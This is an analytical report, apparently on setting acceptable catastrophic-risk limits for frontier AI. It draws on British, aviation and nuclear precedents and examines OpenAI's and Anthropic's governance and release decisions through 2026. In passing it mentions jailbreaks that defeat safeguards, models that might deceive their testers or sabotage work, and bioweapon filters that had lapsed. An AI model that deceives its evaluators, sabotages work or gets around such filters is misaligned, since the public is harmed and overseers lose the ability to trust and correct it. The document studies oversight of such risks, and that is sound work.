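According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose the limit for workers because it was close to the risk in the most dangerous jobs, such as mining and deep-sea fishing. The limit is ten times lower for the public, on whom others impose the risk "in the wider interest of society". For the lowest band, HSE compared 1 in a million with the average person's yearly risk of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 when averaged over a lifetime. It added that some activities with a risk of 1 in a million, such as supplying electricity, save many more lives than they take.

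The upper limit is therefore based on a comparison with risks people already run, the method Fischhoff criticises. Deep-sea fishermen earn a living from taking their risk, but someone harmed by a stranger's use of a chatbot may gain nothing from that use.

In the middle band, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a regulator values preventing a death at $2 million and considers a cost grossly disproportionate once it exceeds ten times the benefit. The operator would have to pay for any measure that costs up to $20 million per death prevented, including the security upgrade in the earlier example, which costs $10 million per death prevented. If costs and benefits counted equally, the operator could refuse the upgrade. Google's principle of proportionality resembles the British test but does not favour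 safety in this way or set an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the cost. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the British test vague and say it causes excessive caution and stifles innovation.

HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, far below the limit for workers. The duty to keep reducing risk matters more in practice, so an AI developer that adopted only the limit would leave out the more demanding requirement.

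Public tolerance also depends on more than the size of a risk. In the late 1990s, the risk of dying from a gas accident in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, low enough for the broadly acceptable band. HSE still pursued landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because people were angry that this was killing tenants, many of them young. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing some adventure activities, with support from a public consultation, even though the historic risk was low.

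The European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains that the bands are also meant to work for risks that nobody can quantify. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because its physical properties made exposure very hard to control, and that decision did not require a probability. A regulator could similarly ban some uses of AI if it had no confidence in any available safeguard.

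HSE is stricter about proposed developments than existing ones. It advises against most new housing near a hazardous plant if residents would face a yearly risk of death above 10 in a million, a tenth of the general limit for the public. Refusing permission for a new estate generally costs less than making an existing site safer. The same reasoning might support a lower risk limit for an unreleased AI model than for one that hospitals and businesses already depend on.

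### When one accident could kill many people

A limit on each person's risk works poorly for a hazard that could reach everyone. In the pathogen example, each person's yearly chance of death was 1 in 16 million, well inside HSE's broadly acceptable band, yet the expected toll was 500 deaths a year. At the band's upper limit of 1 in a million, the expected toll across eight billion people would be 8,000 deaths a year.

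Regulators therefore also limit societal risk, the risk that a single event kills many people. HSE considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure came from a political judgement about the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the installations' risk, and ministers decided the risk that remained after improvements was just tolerable. An official advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods.

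To extend such a limit to other death tolls, analysts use an FN-curve, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people. In the simplest version, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. If F is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, HSE's figure gives

F × N = 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01.

A stricter version requires an accident ten times as deadly to be a hundred times as rare, reflecting a special aversion to large disasters. The formula becomes F × N² = 0.5.

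| Deaths in one event | Limit if F × N stays constant | Limit if F × N² stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 trillion |

Only the first row is HSE's own figure, and HSE cautions that it may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The lower rows show that the limit for catastrophes depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Under the gentler rule, the pathogen model's 1 in 20,000 chance of ten million deaths is 50,000 times the limit. HSE also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk at any probability, which no point on a curve can represent.

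A developer that applied the same frequency limit to every catastrophe would tolerate more expected harm from larger events. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 means 0.1 expected deaths a year if the event kills a thousand people, and 100 if it kills a million.

Regulators set very different limits even for the same number of deaths. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on a survey of maximum limits for events that kill at least 1,000 people. The most lenient is 1 in 10,000 a year, which HSE set in 1991 and later made ten times stricter. The International Maritime Organization still uses the old figure for some purposes. The strictest is the Czech limit for hazardous facilities, 1 in 10 billion, which may be unrealistic for many of those facilities. Koessler and her co-authors cite another survey, in which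 British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat 1 in a million as acceptable for 1,000 deaths, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels require 1 in 100 billion.

These limits differ partly because they cover different things. A per-site limit allows more total risk in a country with more sites, and a per-model limit would allow more total risk as the number of AI models grew.

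### Aviation's one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how often systems on large aircraft, such as flight controls and hydraulics, may fail. Its guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets lower limits for more serious failures.

| Class of failure | Possible effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
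| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure. The objective is for all of an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can have only a hundredth of that allowance:

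1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour.

The FAA began assigning probabilities in 1982, when aircraft designers were adding more and more systems whose failure could be catastrophic. Its main aim was to keep the added systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely.

AI developers could divide an overall limit in the same way. A company that allowed itself a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 each for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would have accepted a total risk of about 3 in 10,000. American regulators of rocket launches once set limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, which left the total roughly unchanged. Ziosi and colleagues mention a 2025 risk management framework for frontier AI, by Campos and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, that adapts established practice from nuclear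 power and aviation.

The unit of exposure is harder to apply to AI. One copy of a model running all year accumulates 8,760 hours, so a failure rate of 1 in a billion per hour gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 114,000. If 10,000 copies run at once and each can fail independently, the same rate gives one catastrophe about every 11 years on average. An hourly limit for AI would need to specify whether it applies to each copy or to all copies combined. It would also need a new definition of catastrophe, since the FAA's starts at two deaths and most AI safety frameworks focus on events that kill thousands.

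The FAA treats a good numerical result as evidence that may not be sufficient on its own, and expects engineering judgement as well. Aircraft designers must also assume that any single component will fail, however reliable it is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. The equivalent rule for AI might be that no single jailbreak or stolen password can lead to mass deaths. Developers could test much of this without estimating how likely an attack is.

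### The American nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines its limits as shares of the risks people already face. For an average person near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, the limit for reactor accidents would be 1 in 2 million per year.

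In choosing these goals, the Commission considered views beyond those of its own staff. The NRC's history of the goals records that its advisory committee on reactor safety and industry bodies such as the Electric Power Research Institute had proposed a numerical approach. Koessler and her co-authors add that the Commission consulted the public and compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor.

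According to the NRC (1998), the Commission told its staff in 1990 to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", and the staff built screening measures from them for deciding whether to impose new requirements on the industry. The goals therefore shape the rules that operators follow, but they are not themselves regulations, and operators do not have to prove directly that each plant meets them.

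Since the goals limit yearly averages, they can hide short periods of much higher risk. The NRC's staff pointed this out for temporary arrangements of a plant, such as during some shutdown work. An AI model could have the same problem. Suppose that its safeguards normally cut a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 20,000, but a new jailbreak defeats all of them for two weeks before the company fixes it. The average for the year becomes

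(50 × 1/20,000 + 2 × 1/1,000) ÷ 52 ≈ 1/11,600.

Two weeks at 20 times the usual risk raise the risk for the whole year by about 70%. A limit for AI might need one figure for the year and another for the worst week.

### Proposals to set a figure for AI

Anderson-Samways and colleagues propose applying other industries' risk limits to Anthropic's safety levels and their equivalents at other companies. They call their suggestion very tentative. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, a developer would set the threshold for its fourth safety level at an annual probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion, and the threshold for its third level 100 times lower.

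These figures refer to inherent risk, before safeguards. In the pathogen example, the model's inherent risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would place it at the fourth level wherever in the range the developer drew the line. The model would then need stronger safeguards, but the brief does not say that a residual risk of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. It separately recommends that companies keep adding safeguards until the risk falls below a limit chosen in advance.

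The brief criticizes Anthropic's 2023 policy, which tentatively placed its fourth level at the point where AI became the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. The brief takes this to mean that the risk from AI would equal the risk from everything else. It cites an estimate that the chance of a biological attack without AI killing more than 1,000 people is above 1 in 100 a year. Anthropic's threshold would then be at least 100 times higher than the most lenient figure in the survey. The threshold would also rise with the risk from other sources. If advances in biotechnology raised the risk without AI to 1 in 10 a year, AI could become ten times as dangerous before reaching the threshold. The brief therefore recommends absolute limits.

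The proposed range is too wide to constrain a company much until someone chooses a point within it. A developer could pick 1 in 10,000 and cite a respectable precedent, although HSE itself later abandoned that figure. Anderson-Samways and colleagues want a government agency or an industry body to set the standard, which would at least stop each developer from choosing its own.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, relies less on numbers. It advises companies and governments to aim for good thresholds now instead of waiting for perfect ones, and proposes specific thresholds for areas including weapons, cyberattacks and discrimination.

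Koessler and her co-authors give the fullest case for a numerical limit, though they do not propose a figure. If a company measures different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can see where safeguards would do the most good. Without a common unit, it may hold cyberattacks to a far stricter standard than biological attacks without noticing. Setting the limit before the assessment also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the staff found is acceptable. A limit leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, which detailed rules might prevent, although a regulator would need considerable expertise to check the results.

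Koessler and her co-authors also describe how regulators in other industries chose their limits. Some looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving. Most seem to have copied other industries, which may be why 1 in a million a year is such a common limit on the risk to an individual. Few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Maritime regulators are an exception. They calculated aviation's benefit per death, using airlines' revenues to measure benefit, and applied the ratio to shipping. Koessler and her co-authors think AI may need a similarly systematic comparison because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. But revenue would be a poor measure, since it may miss benefits such as basic scientific advances.

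Whoever sets a numerical limit must first decide which harms count toward it. A general-purpose model contributes to many events that its developer could neither foresee nor prevent. Koessler and her co-authors suggest that a limit could cover harm to users and harm by criminals while excluding indirect effects such as job losses. The limit must also specify a period. A limit on harm within 12 months suits a company's yearly planning, but it would exclude harm from a weapons project that takes three years.

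Their advice to use risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds resembles the NRC's use of its safety goals. A company could also compare a model's estimated risk with the limit directly, but exceeding the limit would not have to block the release. The company might instead have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests with outside evaluators. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that seems to permit too much risk, if the benefits are substantial or the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. This flexibility is sensible while estimates are poor, but it leaves much of the decision to the company, which can usually find reasons to distrust an estimate it dislikes.

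### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

All of these proposals require estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, but AI has almost no accident record to base them on. A developer relying on operating experience alone would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, added up across all similar models, to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000.

Aviation engineers work with much smaller probabilities, but they can calculate them from the observed failure rates of individual parts. If an aircraft is lost only when two independent components with failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per hour fail in the same hour, the combined rate is 1 in a billion. The FAA publishes standard values for some other events, such as a fire in a cargo compartment (4 in 100 million flights). AI developers have no comparable values for jailbreaks, weapons plots or models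 that deceive their testers.

Attackers make the problem harder because they may respond to a safeguard by looking for another way in and telling others what works, whereas a valve's failure rate does not change when an engineer measures it. The FAA's definition of the outside events that affect an aircraft, such as bird strikes and turbulence, excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, so its one-in-a-billion figure is a poor precedent for misuse, though it may be a better one for accidents. Koessler and her co-authors point out that companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence about who might want to misuse them, so neither can make a good estimate alone.

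One way to proceed is to divide an attack into steps and estimate each separately. For a biological attack, Koessler and her co-authors suggest asking different experts about having the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. No single expert could then easily push the final figure below the limit. But errors multiply. If each of the five steps has a 1 in 10 chance of success given the one before, an attempt succeeds with a probability of 1 in 100,000. If every expert has guessed half the true value, the answer is

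(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125,

which is 32 times higher. If every expert has guessed double the true value, it is 1 in 3.2 million. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, but experts who have all underestimated the same model would tend to err in the same direction.

Nuclear power has had the same trouble, even with far better data. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American group that campaigns on nuclear safety, describes two Tennessee plants, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely to have an accident as Sequoyah, but the ratio fell to two after recalculation. The group also reports that a backup shutdown system in another type of reactor has proved much less reliable than estimated in risk assessments. These examples come from a critic of the industry, but a limit is hard to enforce if a revised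 calculation can change the result more than sixfold.

The usual reply is that developers already rely on estimates of risk without stating them. Koessler and her co-authors argue that companies make these judgements implicitly whenever they decide to develop or release a model. Suppose that a company permits the release of any model above a capability threshold once its safeguards stop 95% of attempts. If the company would accept at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk, its rule makes sense only if the inherent risk is no higher than

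1/100,000 ÷ 0.05 = 1/5,000.

If the company does not believe this about every model the rule covers, it accepts more risk than it thinks. Writing the estimate down would let a biologist or an intelligence analyst say which part looks wrong, though it would not make the estimate accurate.

This reply rebuts the claim that capability thresholds avoid guesswork. It gives weaker support to a strict numerical limit, because a company can roughly judge that a model is too dangerous without being able to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000. With estimates this uncertain, a limit also needs a rule about which estimate to use. In the five-step example, if a thousand deaths were at stake and there were one attempt each year, the model would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the central estimate of 1 in 100,000 but exceed it on the high estimate of 1 in 3,125. The FAA asks manufacturers for a "sufficiently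 conservative" demonstration, which favours the high estimate. An AI developer that published a limit but could choose which estimate to use could still either approve or block the model.

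## Who makes the decision inside the company

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to accept the risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive normally decides together with one other official. Advisers, a board and procedures for staff who object serve as checks on that decision. Their strength depends on whether anyone can stop a release or only comment on it. The table is based on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026).

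| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the model | Staff compile reports on capabilities and safeguards; the Safety Advisory Group judges the residual risk | In-house experts draft a Risk Report; colleagues criticise it |
| Recommending a decision | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body |
| Accepting the risk | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
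| Overruling the decision | The board may reverse it | No stated procedure, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports |
| Changing the policy and its thresholds | Leadership, after the advisory group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust; the chief executive and the officer propose changes |

Google's framework (version 3.1, April 2026) leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" that it does not name. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who sits on this body or whether its members are also responsible for launching the product.

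### OpenAI's advisers, leadership and board

The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It reviews individual models and approves the threat models behind the thresholds. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", so leadership can decide without its participation.

The advisers also depend on the leaders they advise, who appoint them for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and choose the chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group could apparently recommend a release that every other member opposed. Senior staff are a good choice for this role because they know the models and can order changes, but they are not independent.

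Only the board can provide an independent check. Under OpenAI's published framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, the committee has the final say over new releases, including Astra. The two accounts differ most when the committee does nothing, because the release goes ahead if the board can only reverse decisions but is blocked if OpenAI needs the committee's approval. OpenAI's practice may have changed since the framework was published in April 2025.

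Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He had earlier worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI "to an acceptable level". He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates.

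HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 people at one industrial site intolerable at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year. A yearly risk of 4% is 200 times that. Christiano's figure covers more than one company, so it is not an estimate of OpenAI's own risk. He did not say what level of risk he would accept, and the framework gives the whole board the power to reverse decisions.

OpenAI has also described the advisory group's role more loosely since 2025. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group reviews every covered deployment. In November 2026, OpenAI explained its new reviews for research, employee use and release, and wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. Staff now make more decisions at earlier stages, and many may be too small for a senior committee, but OpenAI does not specify which ones the group must see.

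OpenAI's chief executive, who accepts risk under the Preparedness Framework, can also approve changes to its thresholds, though the board can intervene. Several officers, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers OpenAI's legal obligations. The company presents material changes to the board's safety committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI calls this step "oversight" and does not say that either body must approve the changes.

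#### The staff who do the assessing

Under the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to evaluate models, forecast risks and report to the advisory group. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the same month. OpenAI then placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions.

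Chen has a point, because staff who help design a model can prevent problems that a final reviewer could only discover. But an executive responsible for research now also supervises people whose findings could stop that research. OpenAI did stop some work under this structure. In August, Glaese said that teams whose training runs did not yet meet new requirements could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

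### Anthropic's chief executive, board and trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, oversees the safety policy, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, and checks major contracts against the policy. For each Risk Report, the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them.

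Before deciding, Anthropic asks staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consults trusted outsiders. For its August 2026 report, Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may notice mistakes that people miss, but it is hardly an independent reviewer of its own safety.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report and the internal criticism only after the two officials have approved the report. Anthropic set up the Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors.

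Anthropic requires both the board and the Trust to approve a report if comparison with competitors plays a "major role" in its justification. It does not define "major role", and the officer is responsible for interpreting the policy. For example, a report might find that the whole industry poses a high risk, that Anthropic adds little to it, and that its models bring large benefits. The two officials can approve this report alone if the officer considers the benefits the main justification, but the board and the Trust must both agree if the officer considers Anthropic's small addition to the risk a major reason.

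#### What version 3.2 added

In version 3.2 (April 2026), Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also made regular briefings of the Trust a formal requirement. Under version 3.4, the Trust can declare that the public copy of a report omits too much for an outside researcher to judge its conclusions. If the report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic must then commission an external review.

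The Trust can therefore obtain a second opinion even if management does not want one, and management cannot choose the reviewers alone. The Trust cannot use these powers to delay a release. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days but does not promise to wait for them. If the Trust remained dissatisfied, it could use its influence over the choice of directors, but replacing directors could take much longer than releasing a model. It can also speak publicly, as it did in its closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual account of the company's progress towards its stated mission.

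The board must consult the Trust before changing the safety policy, but the Trust has no veto. Because changes need the board's approval, the chief executive cannot change a threshold alone. Even so, five versions of the policy took effect between February and July 2026.

### When employees object

Employees may be the only people able to compare a company's public account with its evidence. Anthropic gives the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 of its employees. Until July 2026, it had promised that version to everyone with regular clearance. They now receive a minimally redacted one. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

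An Anthropic employee who suspects a breach of the policy can report it anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. The board hears about all reports every quarter, including unsubstantiated ones. Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026 it published a revised reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

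OpenAI's framework is less detailed. Any employee can raise concerns about possible violations of the framework or about how the company implements it. OpenAI promises to investigate possible violations and correct those it confirms. Employees can also request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material.

These procedures work best when someone has broken a specific rule. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and left basic prompting techniques out of some tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. An employee who thinks the company followed every step and still accepted too much risk has a harder case to make, because neither company has stated a limit that the decision could exceed.

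Employees who take their concerns to outside experts have less protection. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation and said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

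Korbak, Wang and Balesni reject this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the safety committee and the advisory group. They say they acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, when, according to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its rules. Balesni says he talked to board members and senior executives about his work with outside groups.

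The public evidence does not show who is right, because the letter gives only one side and OpenAI has not identified the information. The researchers do not claim that OpenAI dismissed them for reporting a breach of its framework, so protections for such reports might not have helped them. They fear that colleagues will stop consulting outside experts because nobody knows what the company allows. They ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, which would be useful whichever account is correct.

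Internal objections can still affect a release. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, who had succeeded Heidecke, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The report does not mention a recommendation from the advisory group or any action by the board, so it is unclear whether a formal safety body blocked the release.

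If leadership overruled the advisory group, the public might never find out. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, but it does not promise to publish the group's recommendation.

### Conflicts of interest and the stock market

Most of the people in these chains work for a company that earns money by releasing models. If a release goes badly enough, the company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, while the harm to everyone else can be much larger. Take the earlier example of a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of ten million deaths, and value each death at $2 million. The expected harm is

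10,000,000 × $2 million ÷ 20,000 = $1 billion a year.

If the developer is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would destroy it, the owners' expected loss is

$1 trillion ÷ 20,000 = $50 million a year.

A release that earned $300 million a year would be profitable for the owners, even though the expected harm is more than three times that. The threat of lawsuits cannot make the company account for all of this harm, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

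Executives may care about more than money, and a pandemic could kill them too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange about this in October 2026. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed actions by Anthropic that he thought conflicted with its safety aims, including computing deals worth $500 billion and the end of its unilateral commitments. Amodei answered with his own list, which included filtering biological content aggressively, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

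Mowshowitz accepts that the actions Amodei cites came at substantial cost. They are good evidence that Anthropic's present leaders will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence of what the company would do under different leaders or if the sacrifice were much larger.

Anthropic's stock-market listing could increase the financial pressure. The company launched the roadshow for its share offering on 10 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. Public investors can react to a delay within minutes, and employees who hold shares can see what it costs them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. This gives them legal room to put safety first, but they must still decide how much profit to give up.

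Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pre-training, the first main stage of building its next model, from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and its alignment standards, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved dozens of employees from model development to work such as cybersecurity and monitoring. Investors did not appear to punish the company for the delay, its first major one after the listing. The shares were up 8%, at $99, according to Financial Times figures that HuffPost Greece cites.

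A single price movement is poor evidence that investors favour caution, since other news also moves shares. The delay was short, with a minimum of six weeks, and investors might react very differently to an open-ended pause while competitors continued.

### Whether companies should decide at all

Even a company with no conflict of interest would be accepting risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it and may gain little from the model.

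Companies have practical arguments for making the decision themselves. They hold the test results, usage records and unreleased models. Their methods also change quickly. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which future tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It has found fixed lists of future safeguards "overly rigid". A government that had written Anthropic's 2023 testing rules into law might still have been enforcing them after the company found them outdated. Few governments have enough specialists to challenge a developer's analysis, let alone repeat it.

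These are good reasons to have developers do much of the assessment, but weaker reasons to let them choose the acceptable level of risk. Evidence about a model cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, as in the earlier safety case. A limit also need not change whenever someone invents a better test. British ministers judged the risk at Canvey Island without running the installations.

Setting a risk limit and estimating the risk are hard to separate in practice. In the five-step biological attack example, modest errors by each expert made the final estimate 32 times too low. If only the developer can produce the estimate, it keeps much of its discretion even when someone else sets the limit. To make its limit binding, a government would need some say over which estimate is used.

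Anthropic does not defend company choice as a permanent arrangement. In version 3.4 of its safety policy, it says the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, deciding which companies must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. It favours this because developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, and suggests that auditors or standards bodies could start this work earlier under voluntary agreements.

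This is a significant concession from a company that makes these decisions itself. It commits Anthropic to little for now, because the external reviewers in its policy can criticise a decision but cannot block it. Christiano similarly thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require domestic and international coordination. He wants outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

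Moving the decision to a government would only partly solve the problem of consent. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk on their behalf, but not a company's chief executive. However, about 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, and a pandemic could reach them whether or not an American regulator had approved the model.

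## How the thresholds worked in actual decisions, 2025 to 2026

Between May 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made decisions that show how their thresholds worked in practice. Twice, a company strengthened its protections because it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the later delays had no clear connection with a threshold.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

The relevant threshold for Claude Opus 4 was the one described earlier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. A model that reached it needed the company's third level of protection, ASL-3. Anthropic allowed itself to deploy or store a model only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger.

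Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. A company that cannot show that its model is far below a threshold has to meet the second condition instead. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that a model is over the threshold, in which case it carries the inherent risk of 1 in 1,000 a year from the pathogen example, and that otherwise it carries none. Without safeguards the risk is

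0.2 × 1/1,000 = 1/5,000 a year.

Safeguards that stop 95% of attempts reduce a risk of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. If the company waited for proof before using them, it would run the higher risk in the meantime.

Under version 2.2, a model with the ASL-3 safeguards was acceptable by definition, and Anthropic did not have to estimate the remaining risk of weapons misuse. The decision therefore depended on what the ASL-3 standard required. Anthropic loosened that standard on 14 May, shortly before the release. Until then, the footnote listing attackers whom ASL-3 security did not have to stop had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called the revision minor. After the change, ASL-3 security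 apparently no longer had to stop a skilled engineer who decided on his own to copy the weights.

The change may have made little difference to the danger from biological weapons, since a terrorist group is unlikely to have a senior engineer inside Anthropic. But in the simplified safety case described earlier, the developer had to show that employees and thieves posed a negligible risk, and a standard that leaves out the most capable employees is not enough by itself to show this. The timing also suggests that Anthropic may have fitted the standard to the protections it already had.

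Later in 2025, Anthropic also assessed the risk that Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, might act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. It judged this risk "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). That judgement came after the release, so it did not affect the decision to release.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on some of its traffic from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the problem for eleven months. The Next Web reported its scale in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

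Contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, so few of them are likely to have wanted a weapon. The effect on risk depends on how few. If one in a hundred of the people who might misuse the model had unfiltered access, the share of attempts that got through would be

0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0595,

and the pathogen risk would rise by about a fifth, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 16,800 a year. If it were one in ten, the risk would almost triple, to 1 in 6,900. Either way, Anthropic had accepted the risk on the assumption that its safeguards covered everyone.

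### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic assesses its models together in periodic risk reports and no longer relies on a fixed standard for each model. The second report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on LessWrong, gives a non-exhaustive list of the dangers the report examines: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

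The policy sets thresholds for each danger, but crossing one mostly changes what Anthropic must do and explain. For example, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that at the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic commits to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices. This is less strict than the ASL-3 rule, which barred Anthropic from releasing a model without the required safeguards.

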